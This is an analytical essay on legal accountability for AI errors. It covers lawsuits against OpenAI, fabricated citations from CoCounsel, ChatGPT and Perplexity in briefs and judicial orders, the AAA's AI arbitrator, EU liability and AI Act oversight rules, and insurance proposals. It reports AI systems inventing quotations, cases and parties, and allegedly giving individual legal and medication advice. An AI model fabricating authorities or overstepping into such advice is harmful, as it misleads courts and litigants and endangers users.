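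Philip Young made a similar argument in England about Garfield.Law's software. But at Garfield, named solicitors answer for everything the software produces, whereas OpenAI's argument leaves only Dela Torre to answer. She can answer to the court for her filings, but she is unlikely to be able to repay an insurer $300,000, and she lost the lawyer who had given her the right advice.

On the other hand, if Nippon Life gets everything it asks for, the order could end ChatGPT's legal help for everyone in Illinois. Kalish mentions two studies in which more than 18% of filings by people representing themselves contained writing flagged as AI-generated. Some of those people presumably had good cases and no money for a lawyer. The order would protect opponents from large numbers of bad motions, but only by taking help away from these people as well.

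Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the real failure was in the product's design. It holds that a system should have a built-in boundary between legal information and legal advice, and that neither better accuracy nor a disclaimer can replace it. This approach would make the maker responsible without anyone having to decide what a chatbot knew or wanted. But the boundary is hard to draw. "How long do people have to reopen a case?" is a request for information and "Can I reopen mine?" is a request for advice, yet a user who gets an answer to the first can work out the second by checking the dates in their own case.

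The complaint contains no product liability claim. Kalish reports that Nippon Life raised product liability in its response to the motion to dismiss, arguing that OpenAI is responsible for its tool. Nippon Life also relies on OpenAI's change to its terms on 29 October 2025, which barred people from using ChatGPT to provide tailored legal advice. The insurer says OpenAI could have made this change sooner. But a rule for users doesn't show that ChatGPT stopped answering their legal questions.

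The case was still pending when Kalish wrote about it on 9 October 2026. If the judge refuses to dismiss it, that will mean only that the allegations would support a claim if true, and Nippon Life will still have to prove them.

### *United States v. Farris*

Dela Torre had fired her lawyer before she filed anything. When a lawyer files the AI's work, the court can punish the lawyer and has little reason to look further. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dealt with false quotations from Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel.

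John Farris had pleaded guilty and was appealing against a sentencing enhancement for his leadership role in drug trafficking. Steven Howe, his court-appointed lawyer, had a member of staff upload case documents to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft of the brief. Howe worked on the draft for six hours and later prepared a reply brief the same way. He had practised for 40 years without being disciplined, but he had never used the program for an appeal.

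The judges became suspicious because the brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources, although the sources were real. The brief also claimed that the court had reversed a similar enhancement in *United States v. Washington*, but the court had upheld it. The brief said there was no evidence in *United States v. Anthony* that the defendant had supervised anyone, but he had conceded that he did.

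The court held that lawyers must verify every citation and legal claim whatever tool they use, even one from a trusted supplier. The fact that the cases were real did not excuse Howe. He had also failed in his duties by leaving staff to supervise the AI's work. He received no pay for the appeal, and a new lawyer replaced him on the case. The court referred him for possible discipline and sent its opinion to the Kentucky bar.

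Farris had to start again with new briefs. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1572* dates Howe's main brief to 21 October 2025, so the appeal had been delayed by more than five months when the court ruled on 3 April.

Thomson Reuters faced none of these consequences. It was not a party, and the court made no order against it and did not ask it for an explanation. That is understandable, since the judges were deciding what to do about a lawyer who had misled them. But the opinion doesn't explain why a product connected to a large legal database invented quotations from cases in it. The main evidence that CoCounsel wrote them is Howe's admission, which Thomson Reuters might have disputed, given how long he had spent editing the draft.

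A court could learn more about the error with little effort by inviting the product's maker to explain it in writing. The explanation might be self-serving, but it would help other customers to know whether the error came from the search, the language model or the lawyer's use of the product. The lawyer would still be responsible for filing the brief.

### What the contracts leave to the customer

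A lawyer who has paid for an AI's mistake might try to recover the money from the company that made it, but the contract usually prevents this. The terms in force when Dela Torre began using ChatGPT for legal help limited OpenAI's liability to the greater of $100 and the previous 12 months' fees. Thomson Reuters' general terms for American customers set a similar limit, based on a year's fees for the product involved.

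Suppose a law firm pays $5,000 a year for a research product. The product gives the wrong deadline, nobody checks it, and a client loses a claim worth $200,000. The client can sue the firm for the full amount. If the contract caps the maker's liability at one year's fees, the firm can recover at most $5,000 from the maker, so the firm or its insurer bears the other $195,000.

A large firm may be able to negotiate a higher liability cap, and a court may refuse to apply a cap in a case of fraud. The client never signed the contract, so the cap may not bind her, but she also cannot sue for breach and would need another legal basis for a claim.

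### Suing the maker without a contract

The usual alternatives are negligence and product liability, but American courts generally do not let people use either to recover purely financial losses, meaning losses that do not result from an injury or damage to property. The Illinois Supreme Court adopted this rule in *Moorman* in 1982. One reason for the rule is that a single mistake can cause an almost unlimited number of people to lose money.

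Illinois makes exceptions to this rule for fraud and for businesses that carelessly supply false information to guide other people's business dealings. The second exception might cover a legal research company that sells to a firm advising businesses, but probably not a chatbot that misinforms a tenant about his eviction. The rule may also explain why Nippon Life, whose losses are mostly legal fees, accuses OpenAI of interfering with a contract, a claim that covers financial loss but requires intent.

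A lawsuit from October 2026 does not face this obstacle. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy are suing OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT effectively practised medicine without a licence by designing a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive. They will have to prove this, but product liability law exists to address the kind of harm they allege.

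Someone who lost a legal claim would also have to prove that the software caused the loss. She would have to show what output the software gave her or her lawyer, that they relied on it, and that correct advice would have led to a better result. Farris's sentence might have stayed the same even with a perfect brief. Evidence of the software's output is often missing, and even a client who knows which product was used may find that its maker has since replaced the model.

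If a lawyer used the software, its maker will argue that the lawyer should have caught the mistake. American drug companies have a similar defence, under which they usually need to warn only the doctor, not the patient. The software maker's argument seems fair in a case like *Farris*, where Howe could have looked up three quotations in a few minutes.

The argument is much weaker for an error like the missed amendment in the packaging company's data room. The lawyer bought the product so she would not have to read everything herself, and a maker that sells software on that basis should not avoid liability by pointing out that she did not.

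It would be reasonable for the lawyer to pay for errors that an ordinary check would catch, and for the maker to share the cost of errors it would miss. Makers would then have a reason to show lawyers which files an agent had not opened, because makers would pay less for errors that are easy to spot. They would probably also raise their prices, and some might stop offering long jobs. Courts would have to decide what counts as an ordinary check, which is not obvious for a task that used to take a team of junior lawyers several weeks.

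### The EU's new directive

The European Union has removed some of these obstacles, but mainly for other kinds of harm. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless.

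The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume a defect or a causal link if it appears likely. A maker can be liable for problems that its later updates introduce, and it cannot use its contract to escape liability.

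The directive covers only certain losses, which limits its use to someone who got a bad answer from a chatbot. Individuals can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, but not for property or data they use only for work. The directive does not cover purely financial loss, although EU countries can still allow such claims under their own laws.

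| What happens | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a tenant the wrong deadline, and he has to move to a more expensive flat | No, the loss is purely financial |
| He develops medically recognised depression as a result | Possibly, if he can show a defect and the link |
| An AI agent deletes his family photos while organising his evidence | Yes, for costs such as recovering them |
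| An AI agent destroys a law firm's client files | No, the firm is a business and the data are professional |

The directive's preamble also states that information is not a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that bad advice in an Austrian newspaper column did not make the newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice hurt her foot. A maker of legal AI could argue that a wrong answer is also just information. The customer could reply that the defect is in the program that produced the answer, and that the directive covers programs. No court has had a real chance to choose between these arguments under the new rules.

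The European Commission had also proposed a directive to make it easier to prove that someone's fault led an AI system to cause harm. It could have helped people claim for financial losses in countries whose laws already allow such claims, but the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

### State laws on chatbots and legal advice

American states can avoid the argument about product liability by making rules specifically for software that gives legal help. Texas did this in 1999, after a federal judge banned a program called Quicken Family Lawyer for practising law without a licence. The state legislature decided that selling software is not the practice of law if the product clearly states that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. That law is still in force, and a company like OpenAI would have a good argument that it is protected, even though the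 legislature did not have chatbots in mind.

By contrast, *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* describes a New York bill that would ban chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue. The bill was advancing in March 2026, when Nippon Life sued OpenAI.

A ban on posing as a lawyer would suit the DoNotPay case, in which the company called its product a lawyer. It is less clear whether the ban would cover a chatbot that never claims to have a licence but tells a user that her lawyer is manipulating her and then drafts her motion. Only users would have the right to sue, so such a law might help Dela Torre, who took the advice, but probably not Nippon Life, which paid lawyers to respond.

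## Judges and arbitrators who use AI

Judges imposed most of the penalties described so far, but some judges have themselves issued rulings containing AI errors. Rule 11 does not apply to them. Litigants generally cannot sue a federal judge over a ruling, and only Congress can remove a federal judge, though a council of fellow judges can issue a reprimand for misconduct. In practice, judges answer for their decisions mainly by giving written reasons, which the losing side can challenge on appeal. Written reasons provide much less accountability if software produced them and the judge never checked them.

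### Two orders withdrawn in 2025

In the summer of 2025, two federal judges withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out serious errors in them. Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey had ruled in a securities lawsuit involving the drug company CorMedix. Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and universities.

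Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges in October whether AI was involved. Neals (2025) and Wingate (2025) each replied in a letter that it was.

| | Neals | Wingate |
|---|---|---|
| Order issued | 30 June 2025 | 20 July 2025 |
| Who used AI | A law school intern, for legal research | A law clerk, to help draft the order from public court papers |
| Tool | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
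| What chambers skipped | Several levels of review, including a citation check | The same |
| Who found the errors | Defence lawyers, who wrote to the court on 22 July | The state's lawyers, within two days |
| What changed | A written ban on generative AI for research and drafting, and a stricter review process | A second clerk reviews every draft, and the final draft comes with printed copies of all cited cases |
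| Discipline | Unspecified "action" over the intern's conduct | Unspecified "action" over the clerk's conduct |

The New Jersey order contained fake quotations, including some falsely attributed to the defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*. In his letter to Wingate, Grassley (2025) listed misquoted law, unsupported facts, people who were not parties to the case, and declarations from four people who did not appear in it.

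Both judges said, partly in identical words, that an early draft had gone onto the docket, the official record of a case, without the usual review. Neals added that the intern had used ChatGPT without permission, against his own policy and the law school's. He had previously given staff his policy only by word of mouth. He called the episode "unforeseeable", although he had already prohibited what the intern did.

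Neither judge explained who had put the draft on the docket or whether he had read it first. Those facts matter more than which chatbot the staff used. If the judge read the Mississippi order, he reviewed it poorly, because he overlooked plaintiffs who had never joined the case. If he did not read it, the order took effect without a decision by the only person in chambers entitled to make one.

Grassley complained of a double standard. He told the Senate that a lawyer cannot excuse a bad brief by blaming a paralegal, and that judges also put their names on their orders. The comparison is fair. The judge in *Johnson v. Dunn* removed all three lawyers from the case, though only one had used ChatGPT, while Neals kept his case and issued a new opinion. A footnote acknowledged that he had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion", but did not mention AI.

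Grassley also worried that the errors were found only because the parties could afford good lawyers. Someone representing herself might well notice that an order named the wrong plaintiffs, but she would be much less likely to look up a precedent that a federal judge had cited against her.

### The fake case in the corrected order

Wingate's correction did not remove all the errors. *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) describes the state's appeal to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi.

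The original order named 11 plaintiffs who were not in the case and two defendants whom nobody had sued. It also claimed, without evidence, that three universities had already cancelled programmes because of the law. Wingate's court replaced the order with a corrected version, also dated 20 July, and called the problems clerical. Wingate later told Grassley that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm certain information, not an error in the core legal reasoning.

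In August 2025, he issued a preliminary injunction that would have blocked parts of the law while the case continued. According to the appeal opinion, as quoted in Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), the injunction incorporated the corrected order by reference. At the appeal hearing on 31 August 2026, it emerged that the corrected order cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a case that does not exist.

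By then the fake case had been on the docket for 13 months. It was still there when Wingate told Grassley about his new safeguards. Printing every cited case would have exposed it immediately, but apparently nobody in chambers went back and did this for the corrected order. The state's lawyers had found the obvious errors in the first version, and Wingate's staff may have assumed there were no others.

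On 22 October 2026, the Fifth Circuit threw out the injunction and ordered the chief district judge to reassign the case, which it rarely does. According to the National Law Review's *Legal Analysis So Poor That It Hardly Deserves the Label* (2026), the panel reasoned that Wingate had cut the false facts without explaining why the order should stand without them. It also thought that, after such an embarrassment, he might be tempted to prove he had been right. The panel concluded that sending the case back to him would damage public respect for the courts, and that the benefits of a new judge outweighed the drawbacks of starting again.

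The panel also thought Wingate had got the law badly wrong, so AI was not the only reason he lost the case. Judge Jerry Smith wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law to suit a policy agenda. The remark is sarcastic, but the problem is real. An appeals court is supposed to review a judge's reasoning, and Smith could not tell whether the reasoning he was reading was the judge's or an AI's.

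The appeal held Wingate to account in a meaningful and public way. But the teachers, parents and students who had won the injunction lost it, though they had not written the order. They might have lost it on the law anyway. The Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026) reported that they still had several weeks to ask for a rehearing.

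The panel could examine the original order only because the state had filed a copy as an exhibit. Wingate had taken it off the public docket so that nobody would cite it by mistake, and Neals had done the same with his. Stamping "withdrawn" on every page and leaving the order on the docket would have served that purpose without hiding the evidence.

Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that an Oklahoma state judge drafted an order citing two cases that do not exist. He told an investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research. A rule requiring staff to tell the judge when they use AI would not have helped, because the judge had used it himself. Someone other than the judge would have had to look up the cases.

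### Guidance for the federal courts

The federal courts sent interim guidance on AI to all judges and staff on 31 July 2025, 11 days after Wingate's first order. Its main points appear in a letter to Grassley from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), which supports the federal judiciary:

- Judges should be wary of delegating core judicial functions to AI, including deciding cases.
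- They should take extreme care when using it on new legal questions.
- Users should independently verify everything it produces.
- Both the people who use AI and those who approve its use are accountable for the work.
- Users should consider whether to disclose it, and to whom.

These recommendations are sensible, but the letter describes no penalty for ignoring them. The office also did not systematically track cases where judges acted on AI use in court filings, so it had little basis for judging how common the problem was. Requiring every court to report orders withdrawn because of AI errors would be an easy first step.

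Grassley praised a New York judge, John Cronan, for requiring lawyers to disclose AI use and certify that they personally reviewed each filing. Grassley suggested that judges hold themselves to the same standard. A judge could add a line to each order confirming that the judge had read it and that someone had opened every authority cited. That line would not guarantee a careful reading, but it would at least answer the question that Neals and Wingate left open.

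### The AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute instead of a court. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which administers such cases, launched an "AI arbitrator" on 3 November 2025. It handles only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents, without hearing witnesses (AAA, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). Both parties must agree to use it; otherwise, they get an ordinary arbitration.

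The name is misleading, because a person issues the award. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* sets out the process:

1. The parties submit their claims and evidence.
2. The software summarises each side's submissions, and the parties confirm that the summaries are accurate.
3. The software analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award that cites the documents.
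4. A human arbitrator whom the AAA has trained reviews the draft, revises it if necessary, and issues it.

Suppose a subcontractor claims $40,000 for extra concrete. The contract requires written approval for extra work, but the site manager told him by email not to bother with the paperwork. If the software leaves the email out of its summary, the subcontractor will probably notice, because his case depends on it. If the summary includes the email but the draft award wrongly treats it as legally irrelevant, his earlier confirmation of the summary doesn't help him, and only the arbitrator can correct the mistake.

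Asking the parties to check the summary is a good idea that courts could copy. The parties know the facts best, and they can correct mistakes before the software reaches a conclusion. The state's lawyers in Mississippi spotted most of the problems in Wingate's order within two days, so they would probably have caught the invented plaintiffs in a draft. Some California courts already publish tentative rulings before a hearing, which gives lawyers a similar chance to point out errors. An emergency order may not leave time for this, and a party without a lawyer may confirm a summary that omits her best argument.

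Bridget McCormack, who runs the American Arbitration Association (AAA), writes that the arbitrator is responsible for finding and correcting any deficiencies before issuing the award, and that the award remains the arbitrator's own (McCormack). That makes clear who is responsible, but not how much of the file the arbitrator must read or whether she should form a view before opening the software's draft. The AAA advertises "100% Human Judgment" on its product page, but the software has already weighed the evidence and applied the law by the time she sees the case. A federal judge who worked this way would come close to the kind of delegation that the courts' guidance warns against, though parties to an arbitration have at least agreed to this process.

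A judge or arbitrator could write down a provisional decision before seeing the AI's draft and then explain any difference between the two. This should reduce automation bias, but it would also use up much of the time the software saves.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has so far published results on speed and cost. McCormack reports that cases in early testing finished 20% to 25% faster and cost at least 35% less. The AAA's *AI Arbitrator* page now lists the cost saving as 35% to 45%. If most of that comes from the arbitrator's time, a case that used to take an arbitrator ten hours might now take six. Nobody seems to have published how many cases have gone through the system, how often arbitrators change the drafts, or whether the awards are as accurate as ordinary ones.

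The AAA could test how the software's drafts affect the quality of arbitrators' awards. It has plenty of past disputes to use, since it trained the software on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to Mayer Brown (2025). It could take a hundred disputes that it had kept out of the training, give the software's drafts to half of a group of arbitrators, and have the other half work unaided. A separate panel could then judge the awards without knowing which ones were written with the drafts. Checking whether the new awards agree with the original ones would be a weaker test, because the original arbitrators may have been wrong.

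Accuracy matters especially in arbitration because a bad award is difficult to overturn. American courts can set one aside for reasons such as fraud, bias or an arbitrator exceeding her powers, but generally not because she got the law wrong. Most awards are also confidential. A losing party who discovered that an award cited an invented case might not be able to do much about it.

Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* says that the AAA's service is open only to low-value cases without complex factual or legal issues, but that the AAA plans to extend it to other industries and larger claims.

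### The EU's rules for courts and arbitrators

The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on both the maker of such a system and the organisation that uses it. Annex III of the Act lists the uses it classes as high-risk, including helping a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a particular case. The list also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. A system like the AAA's would very probably count as high-risk if someone offered it in the EU.

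Software that a law firm uses to research and draft for clients generally falls outside this category, even when the resulting brief goes to a judge. The Act's high-risk rules therefore do not apply to most of the products in the earlier cases, such as the program in *Cork v Smith*.

Article 6(3) also exempts some minor uses by courts, which might include software that sorts incoming documents, polishes the wording of a judgment the judge has already written, or translates a file. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and a human's approval of the result is not enough to qualify a system for it. Bauer reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines would keep a system in the high-risk category if the person supervising it could not overturn its output in practice.

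General-purpose chatbots such as Perplexity and ChatGPT are harder to classify, because a system's category depends largely on its maker's intended use. Under Article 25, a court that officially adopted one for deciding cases could take on the maker's duties. This scheme does not fit very well when an intern secretly uses ChatGPT against a judge's instructions, because the court has not adopted the tool.

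Article 14 requires the maker to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

| What the overseer must be able to do | What that could mean for a judge with an AI draft |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong | Know that it can invent parties as well as cases |
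| Stay aware of automation bias | Look for reasons to reject a draft that reads well |
| Interpret its output correctly | Tell a quotation from a paraphrase |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Decide the case the other way |
| Interrupt or stop the system | Prevent it from putting an order on the docket |

The last two are similar to an approval gate, but the first three depend on what the overseer knows. For the most sensitive uses of face recognition and similar technology, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for courts, so Wingate's plan for a second clerk goes beyond what the Act requires.

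Article 26 applies to the "deployer", the organisation using the system, which here would be the court or the arbitration body. The deployer must follow the maker's instructions, monitor how the system performs and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. Article 86 lets people significantly affected by certain decisions ask for an explanation of the system's role, which comes closer to answerability than anything the parties in New Jersey or Mississippi received.

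These duties do not yet apply to courts or arbitrators. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. The technical standards meant to explain how to meet Article 14 were also late. Nannini and colleagues found that the one covering human oversight was still a working draft in early 2026.

Enforcement against courts may be weak even after 2027. Each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined under the Act, and regulators must not interfere with judges acting in their judicial role. Without the second limit, a government could use an AI inspection to put pressure on a judge it disliked. But the two limits also mean that a private arbitration body would probably face more outside scrutiny than a court using the same software.

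### The overseer as a "liability sponge"

Melanie Fink, an EU law scholar, objects that the human overseer can become a "liability sponge", who takes the blame when the system goes wrong. This is much the same worry as the moral crumple zone. Once the law gives someone the power to override the software, any error that gets through looks like that person's failure to use the power. Wingate's letter fits this pattern. He gave the root cause as "a lapse in human oversight" and did not discuss why Perplexity had produced so much false material.

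Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act can be read as spreading responsibility to those who control the overseer's working conditions, rather than leaving it all with her. Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that a person can oversee it, and Article 26 requires the court or arbitration body to choose someone competent and give her real authority. If a clerk approves a false summary because the software hid its sources, the maker may have broken Article 14. If she had no training, or her employer ignored her objections, the employer may have broken Article 26.

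That is a good answer to the claim that the Act intends the overseer to take all the blame, but it is less convincing about what would happen in practice. As Bauer points out, a regulator can see that an organisation assigned and trained an overseer, but cannot easily see whether she can still catch a mistake. The Act also sets no minimum time for review, although a court could reasonably read "necessary support" to include enough time. A person who loses a case because of poor oversight is not automatically entitled to compensation under either article, and would still need an appeal or some other legal claim.

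The objection also applies less to judges than to their staff. A judge does not fit the description of a liability sponge well, because he can refuse to use the software, take another week over the decision or write it himself. The intern and the clerk had far less power, and the judges reported taking action only over what those two did. They chose to use the tools, so they were not blameless, but they had no authority to issue an order.

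An arbitrator reviewing AI drafts could be in a worse position than a judge if her fee covered only six hours on a file that needed ten. She could refuse to sign until she had read everything, but she would be working the last four hours unpaid. Under Article 26, an arbitration body in the EU would have to give her the support she needs, and paying for those hours seems the most obvious way to do that.

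## Insurance and licensing as alternatives to lawyer review

Paying an arbitrator to spend four extra hours checking the software's work may be worth it when $40,000 is at stake, but in a small enough dispute, paying anyone to check it costs more than the dispute is worth. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2026) proposes that companies offering legal AI to the public insure their users against its mistakes instead of having lawyers review what it produces. Utah and Arizona have tried another approach, licensing the business as well as the individual lawyer.

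### A $50 plane ticket

In a 2024 workshop paper, Amir and colleagues imagine a passenger, Joe, whose airline cancels his $50 flight and won't refund him. A lawyer would charge $500, so Joe gives up or takes whatever the airline offers. With a $10 AI tool, he can afford to make a claim. Even mediocre advice is worth having at that price, provided a mistake can't cost him more than the fare and the $10.

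In *Kruse v. Karlen*, a Missouri appeals court ordered a man who represented himself to pay $10,000 after he filed a brief full of invented cases. A 1% chance of a penalty that size would cost Joe $100 on average, twice the price of his ticket, and he probably wouldn't know about the risk.

Joe could sue the company that made the tool, but Amir and colleagues think this is mostly hopeless. The company's terms will describe its product as "legal information" and disclaim liability. Proving what went wrong in the software takes experts. Joe used the tool because he couldn't afford a lawyer, so he can't afford one to sue the company either.

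Many of these companies are also too small to pay for the harm their software could cause. A start-up with £200,000 in the bank loses £200,000 whether its software causes £200,000 of harm or £4 million, so it has little financial reason to prevent the larger loss. Economists call such a company judgment-proof.

The paper argues that compulsory human review makes cheap services expensive, limits how many people they can reach, and gives false comfort when reviewers are tired or complacent. The cost objection is the strongest. Reviewers do miss errors, but in the Los Angeles debt trial they caught most of the assistant's mistakes, so dropping review would let more errors through. It is unclear whether insurance can make up for that.

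### What the insurance would pay for

Under the proposal, a company would buy a policy before offering its service to the public. A user harmed by an error would claim directly from the insurer, using a standard form. The insurer would check that the policy covered that kind of error, calculate the loss and pay.

In the paper's example, a mistake by a company's software gets a $5,000 small claim dismissed. The insurer ensures that the user receives $5,000, of which the company pays $1,000 as a deductible. Companies with more claims would also pay higher premiums. Companies would presumably pass these costs on, so every user would pay a little to protect the few who suffer a serious loss.

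Insurance would first cover errors that are easy to verify, such as a missed deadline or a claim filed in the wrong court. It could extend to legal analysis and strategy once insurers had some experience. This order is sensible because errors in analysis and strategy are harder to verify, as two lawyers may disagree about whether an argument was worth making.

Ordinary liability insurance would not always compensate users harmed by legal AI, because it pays only when the insured company is legally liable. If the company has validly disclaimed liability, its insurer may owe the user nothing. To cover these users, either the law would have to make companies liable without proof of carelessness, or the policy would have to promise payment whether or not the company was liable, which would make it more like a product guarantee.

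Amir and colleagues suggest three ways companies might come to buy the insurance, without choosing between them. Governments could require it, companies could want protection once courts started holding them liable, or companies could use it to attract customers. A company that bought cover to attract customers would have an incentive to advertise it prominently and define the covered errors narrowly.

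The $5,000 example also assumes that the user would have won. If she had a 60% chance of winning, her claim was worth about $3,000, and a $5,000 payout leaves her better off than competent help would have. To pay her the right amount, the insurer has to estimate how a hearing that never happened would have gone, which is one of the questions that make negligence claims slow and expensive.

One argument for insurance is that it would remove the barriers to proving fault and causation. It could remove the need to prove carelessness, but the insurer would still have to decide whether the software made an error and what difference it made. A fixed tariff, such as half the value of any claim lost through a missed deadline, would be quicker but cruder.

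Either way, some users will disagree with the decision. The paper promises a process for resolving disputes but leaves the details for later. Those details matter because a user without a lawyer would be arguing with a company that makes more money when it pays less. She would need someone independent of the insurer to decide the dispute, free of charge.

### What a payment leaves out

Suppose a tenant loses her home because the software gave her the wrong hearing date, and the insurer pays her £2,000. She still doesn't have her home or know why the date was wrong, and a fast claims process makes it easier for the insurer to pay without finding out. A policy could instead pay for a lawyer to ask the court to reopen the case, which might be worth more to her than the money.

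Insurance gives companies a stronger reason to improve than sanctions do, because a sanction usually falls on the lawyer who signed, while a higher premium falls on the company that chose and tested the software. Insurers could also demand changes before anyone is hurt. Amir and colleagues point to cyber insurers, which scan their customers' computer systems for weaknesses. One of them, At-Bay, threatens to double the premium of a customer who insists on using software that hackers often break into.

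Unlike outdated software, legal advice that leaves out the best argument can't be reliably recognised by a scanner, so an insurer would have to pay lawyers to read some of the output. The paper lists random sampling among the insurer's tools, so human review would return on a smaller scale. This review might be better than a firm's own, because an insurer loses money when its checkers miss something, whereas Philip Young both profits from Garfield.Law and decides how much of its work to check.

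### Ten pounds a matter, or £4 million

Suppose a company handles 10,000 matters a year, 0.5% of them go wrong, and each error costs the client £2,000. That is 50 errors and £100,000 in losses, or £10 a matter before the insurer's costs and profit. If the errors are unrelated, the number will fall between about 36 and 64 in 19 years out of 20, so the insurer can be fairly confident of paying less than £130,000 a year.

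Now suppose an update to the language model introduces a flaw that affects 20% of the matters.

| What happens in the year | Clients who claim | Insurer pays | Cost per matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 unrelated errors, and every client notices | 50 | £100,000 | £10 |
| 50 unrelated errors, and one client in ten notices | 5 | £10,000 | £1 |
| One flaw in 20% of matters, and every client notices | 2,000 | £4 million | £400 |

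If a flaw like that happens once in 50 years, it adds only £8 to the average cost of a matter. But premiums of £18 a matter bring in £180,000 a year, so the insurer would need more than 22 years' premiums to pay for one bad year.

Insurers normally deal with rare, large losses by covering many customers. With 100 such companies, premiums would come to £18 million a year. On average, two companies would have a flaw each year, costing £8 million in total, and the unrelated errors would cost another £10 million, so the premiums would cover both.

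This works only if the flaws are independent. If all 100 companies build their products on the same language model, one bad update could hit all of them in the same week and cost £400 million. If that happens once every 50 years, the average annual cost is still £8 million. But an insurer without £400 million to hand would fail, and clients would go unpaid in the year when most of them needed the money.

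Nobody knows whether such a flaw would occur once in 50 years or once in five, because the models change too quickly for insurers to build up a useful claims history. Amir and colleagues accept that there is little data, and recommend starting with narrow risks and clear limits on cover. They say widespread errors would bankrupt a small company, but don't discuss what the same errors would do to its insurer. Insurance would shift the losses to a richer company, which would not necessarily be able to cover them either.

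Policy limits protect the insurer at the clients' expense. Liability policies often allow the insurer to treat all claims with the same cause as one claim. If the limit for one claim were £1 million, each of the 2,000 clients would get £500 towards a loss of £2,000.

The insurer could also reduce the loss by requiring the company to try each update on 5% of its matters first. A flaw affecting one matter in five would then reach 100 clients instead of 2,000 and cost £200,000, provided somebody noticed it before the full release. The insurer could also limit how many of its customers rely on the same model, though this would be hard with so few leading models.

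### Insurers and law firms

Some law firm insurance policies already limit cover for AI-related losses. A broad enough exclusion would undermine a licensed firm's main advantage over a chatbot. Named solicitors would still be responsible for work they had not read, but they might be unable to pay for a mistake that affected hundreds of clients.

An insurer willing to cover such a firm should ask how the firm's reviewers do in tests with planted errors, and whether the firm can find every client whose work relied on a particular version of the AI model. A firm that could not answer these questions might still get insurance, but it ought to pay more. Asking whether the firm has a written AI policy would be nearly useless, because Pinsent Masons and Sullivan & Cromwell could both have answered yes.

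### Utah's sandbox

Insurance mostly takes effect after something has gone wrong, while a licence lets a regulator ask questions beforehand. In August 2020, Utah's Supreme Court opened a regulatory sandbox, a trial in which approved businesses may do things the rules normally forbid while a regulator watches for harm. According to LawSites' *Five Years After Reform, Stanford Study Offers Comprehensive Look at Legal Innovation* (2025), businesses could request exemptions from both the ban on outside ownership of law firms and the rules on who may practise law. In principle, Utah could therefore have licensed software to give legal advice.

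The regulator sorted businesses into low, moderate and high innovation by how far they departed from the usual arrangements. High innovation meant little or no involvement by a lawyer. A business's level determined how often it had to report data, and the regulator could audit the quality of work by moderate and high innovation businesses.

*An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025) covers results to January 2024. By then 105 businesses had applied. The court had 51 registered, 37 of them low-innovation and 14 moderate-innovation. It had approved one high-innovation business, which withdrew before serving any customers. Lawyers, or staff and form-filling software working with them, provided about four-fifths of the services. Utah's figures therefore provide very little evidence about legal AI working alone.

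The complaint rate looks very low. Customers had received 76,216 services and made 14 complaints. Nine were about harm, such as a wrong legal result or a right they had failed to use, which is one harm complaint for every 8,468 services. The evaluation reports one complaint of any kind for every 4,011 services, but its counts work out at one in 5,444. The regulator audited moderate-innovation businesses three times and found no substantial harm.

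An error rate of 0.5% would have meant about 381 errors in those services. Nine complaints could mean that the services had a much lower error rate, or that most customers with a bad result never realised it. There is no comparable count for ordinary law firms, so nobody can tell whether the sandbox did better or worse.

A Utah working group on AI came to a similar view. According to its draft report of 26 August, included in the papers for the Utah Supreme Court's *Workgroup Meeting* (2026), it isn't possible "to glean much from an absence of data". The draft describes a regulator with two full-time employees, a volunteer board that met monthly, and no technology experts. A separate state office for AI policy has five staff and has supervised only three companies since May 2024. It consulted therapists before approving a therapy app. Legal AI probably needs close to that much attention,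 which may be hard to provide with more companies to supervise.

### From vetting to disclaimers

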